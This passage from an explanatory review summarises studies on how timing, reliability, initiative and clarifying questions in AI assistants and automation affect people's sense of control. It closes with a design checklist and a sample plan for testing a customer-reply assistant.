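These figures aren't a limit for machines in general. The drivers' ratings stayed high even when braking began about 600 ms early, perhaps because a car slows gradually and the drivers pressed the pedal themselves. People probably notice much sooner when something moves their own finger.

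A fixed lead also fails when people decide not to act. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that stimulates the user's muscle only after detecting the electrical activity that occurs in it just before a movement. Twelve people had to press a sensor when a green light came on but not when a red one did.

| Measure | Triggered by the person's own muscle | Triggered at a fixed time |
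|---|---|---|
| Rated control, green light (1–7) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Rated control, red light (1–7) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89% | 50% |

The fixed version stimulated the finger even at a red light, so its low rating there is unsurprising. Three people also said they had disengaged from the task, and one of them stopped paying attention. The new device lost some speed by waiting for the person's decision, as it saved only 23 ms in a simpler test. Ordinary software can often avoid this trade-off by preparing an action early and carrying it out later. For example, an email program could write a reply in advance but send it only when the user clicks.

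### Does a more reliable system leave people feeling more in control?

Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found the opposite on a measure based on time estimates. The 34 people they analysed watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key, and on others the computer chose it. Depending on its reliability setting, the computer was on average worse than the participants, about as good, or better. After each press, participants estimated the delay before a sound.

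| System's reliability | Average error in the time estimate | Rated usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −159 ms | 45 |
| Medium | −146 ms | 55 |
| High | −127 ms | 67 |

A more negative error suggests stronger binding, so people apparently felt most in control with the least reliable system. Reliability had this effect only when the system showed its confidence in each answer. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the task when they can see that the assistance is poor.

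The time estimates may have measured only effort. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger for keys the computer had chosen (−156 ms) than for keys people had chosen (−121 ms), the opposite of what one would expect from the cockpit. The researchers deliberately didn't ask people to rate their control, because the answers might have influenced their ratings of the system. The result for acceptance is easier to interpret. People found more reliable systems more useful.

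A more reliable system can make its users less attentive. Wen and colleagues describe a study of automatic emergency braking in which drivers were most engaged, and avoided every collision, with a system that missed half of the hazards. With more sensitive systems, many drivers crashed because they didn't react in time to a hazard the system had missed.

Displaying a system's confidence may be a better way to direct people's attention to the cases that need it than making the system fail on purpose. Brakes, for example, should not be built to miss hazards just to keep drivers alert. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' experiment, people made more correct choices when they could see the system's confidence, but the improvement was statistically significant only with the most reliable system.

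### Who starts, and who steers?

People probably feel more in control when they ask for help than when it arrives uninvited, but asking takes effort, and they have to realise that they need help. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements with 66 people solving sliding-block puzzles. In one, people pressed a button and chose how many moves the AI should make. In the other, they decided beforehand how long they could be inactive before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make.

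Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and five cents per AI move. People did about equally well with both arrangements, but they viewed the AI more positively with the timer, even when they had little money left.

The timer is a mild form of system initiative. The user had set the rule for when the AI would help, so it never had to guess, and it always took the shortest route to the solution. In both conditions, people could stop it halfway. The result supports letting users set a policy in advance, as the pharmacy's operator did, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that uses its own predictions to decide when to interrupt.

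In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), some writers welcomed unrequested ideas, while one felt that "my territory was invaded" but appreciated suggestions about phrasing. That complaint fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that people generally attribute more ownership to someone whose AI is less proactive.

In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) plan a four-week experiment with a writing assistant, varying who starts the interaction and how far users can direct the AI. They expect people to feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves, and expect the ability to steer the AI to reduce the loss of agency when they don't. They have not yet reported results.

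A system should let users steer its output, not just tailor it to them. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites a study in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but not when the system merely personalised it.

### When should a system stop and ask?

A system can let people steer by asking what they want before it starts. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents a tool for making images, stories and videos that shows its assumptions before it generates anything. For example, if someone asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party, the tool may assume that the party is on a patio. The user can change this, answer questions about other details or leave a choice to the AI.

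Eight people from the researchers' institution tried the tool for half an hour. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than the AI tools they normally used. They were split on ownership, and one person who had chosen from options at every step no longer knew whether the result was what they had originally wanted. The study had no control group, and participants were comparing a colleague's new tool with their memories of other tools, so their ratings may be too generous.

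A more controlled comparison suggests the opposite. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) tested a tool that helps people reply to emails by asking them questions. People felt less agency and control with it than when they wrote without AI or gave an AI their own instructions. They agreed almost perfectly on how the three methods ranked for agency, scoring 0.95 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings.

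The difference may lie in who sets the agenda. People using the image tool began with their own idea, and the tool asked about what they had left out. In the email tool, questions replaced people's own instructions, so the AI chose which decisions they would make. If so, a system should first let people state what they want, then ask only about what remains unclear.

In research published in 2026 and described in heise's *Apple Study*, 20 people gave tasks such as online shopping to what they thought was an AI agent but was really a researcher in the next room. They wanted the agent to pause when a choice was ambiguous instead of picking at random. They also wanted more control over purchases, account changes and messages to other people, but if the agent checked everything with them, they might as well do the task themselves.

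Easy reversal should make unrequested help more tolerable, but the evidence is thin. The study of writing support suggests, only as a hypothesis, that people feel freer to reject a suggestion they spent no effort requesting, which could strengthen their sense of control. Luo and colleagues gave everyone a stop button, so their experiment can't show what difference the button made.

### A checklist

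| Question for the design team | Evidence that it helps people feel in control | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system show its next action while the user can still stop it? | Limited | Moderate for acceptance and trust, mixed for performance |
| Does it wait until the user has decided to act? | Fairly strong: very large effects, but in small groups | Fewer unwanted actions, at some cost in speed |
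| Is it reliable, and does it show when it is unsure? | None for reliability; time estimates point the other way | Good for acceptance, but drivers may pay less attention |
| Can users decide when help arrives, or set a rule for it? | Weak | One experiment found that users liked setting a rule |
| Does it ask only about what the user has left unclear? | Mixed: questions helped in one small study and hurt in another | Users say they want it to pause |
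| Can users reject or undo its work easily? | An untested hypothesis | Users object to some actions even when they can undo them |

### Testing a product

Suppose a company has software that drafts replies to customers and proposes refunds. The company could compare four versions of the software to decide how much to let it do.

| Version | The software | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does nothing | Writes and sends every reply |
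| B | Drafts a reply on request | Asks for a draft, edits it and sends it |
| C | Drafts every reply and displays the proposed refund | Edits, approves or rejects |
| D | Does the same, then sends the reply after a minute | Can edit or stop it first |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of having help, comparing B with C shows the effect of who starts, and comparing C with D shows the effect of replacing approval with a veto. Versions B, C and D should use the same AI model, because people feel more in control when the results are better, and differences in quality would skew the comparisons. The company should also tell employees exactly what the software does.

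The test could last six weeks. Everyone uses version A in the first week as a baseline. The company then randomly assigns each person to one version for four weeks, the length Sarraf and Iden chose, and looks mainly at the last of those weeks, when the novelty has worn off a little. In the sixth week everyone returns to version A, which shows whether they can still do the work and whether losing the help makes it less interesting.

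| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Control over the result | Weekly rating from 1 to 7 of control over what customers received |
| Control over the assistance | Weekly ratings of whether help came at the right moments and in the right amount |
| Felt responsibility | How responsible employees would feel for a wrong refund, with a separate rating for the software |
| Intrinsic motivation | The interest and enjoyment items of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory |
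| Real influence | How often employees change or stop a reply, and whether that improves it |
| Attention | Share of deliberately planted mistakes they catch, with a filter to stop the rest from reaching customers |

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) includes a questionnaire about an assistant for exploring data dashboards, and a team could adapt its items on the timing and amount of help. When users report feeling more in control, the behavioural measures show whether they actually have more influence.

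The company can skip measuring intentional binding. Nagai and colleagues (2024) found in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* that a tone seemed to come 86 ms earlier when people had pushed a switch to cause it. It also seemed to come 72 ms earlier after a tingle on the arm that caused no movement. Only the perceived time of the action distinguished voluntary pushes from the other conditions, and measuring that requires the clock task, which doesn't suit ordinary work.

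Before starting, the company should decide how large a loss of control would matter. Suppose it chooses half a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that two equally good versions differ by less than that, with the usual 5 per cent error rate, it needs about

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.5² = 69 people per version.

A company would need 276 people to test all four versions, or 138 to test only the two it most wants to compare. A company with only 20 employees can still look for large drops in how much in control they feel and count the mistakes they miss, but finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that their sense of control is unchanged.
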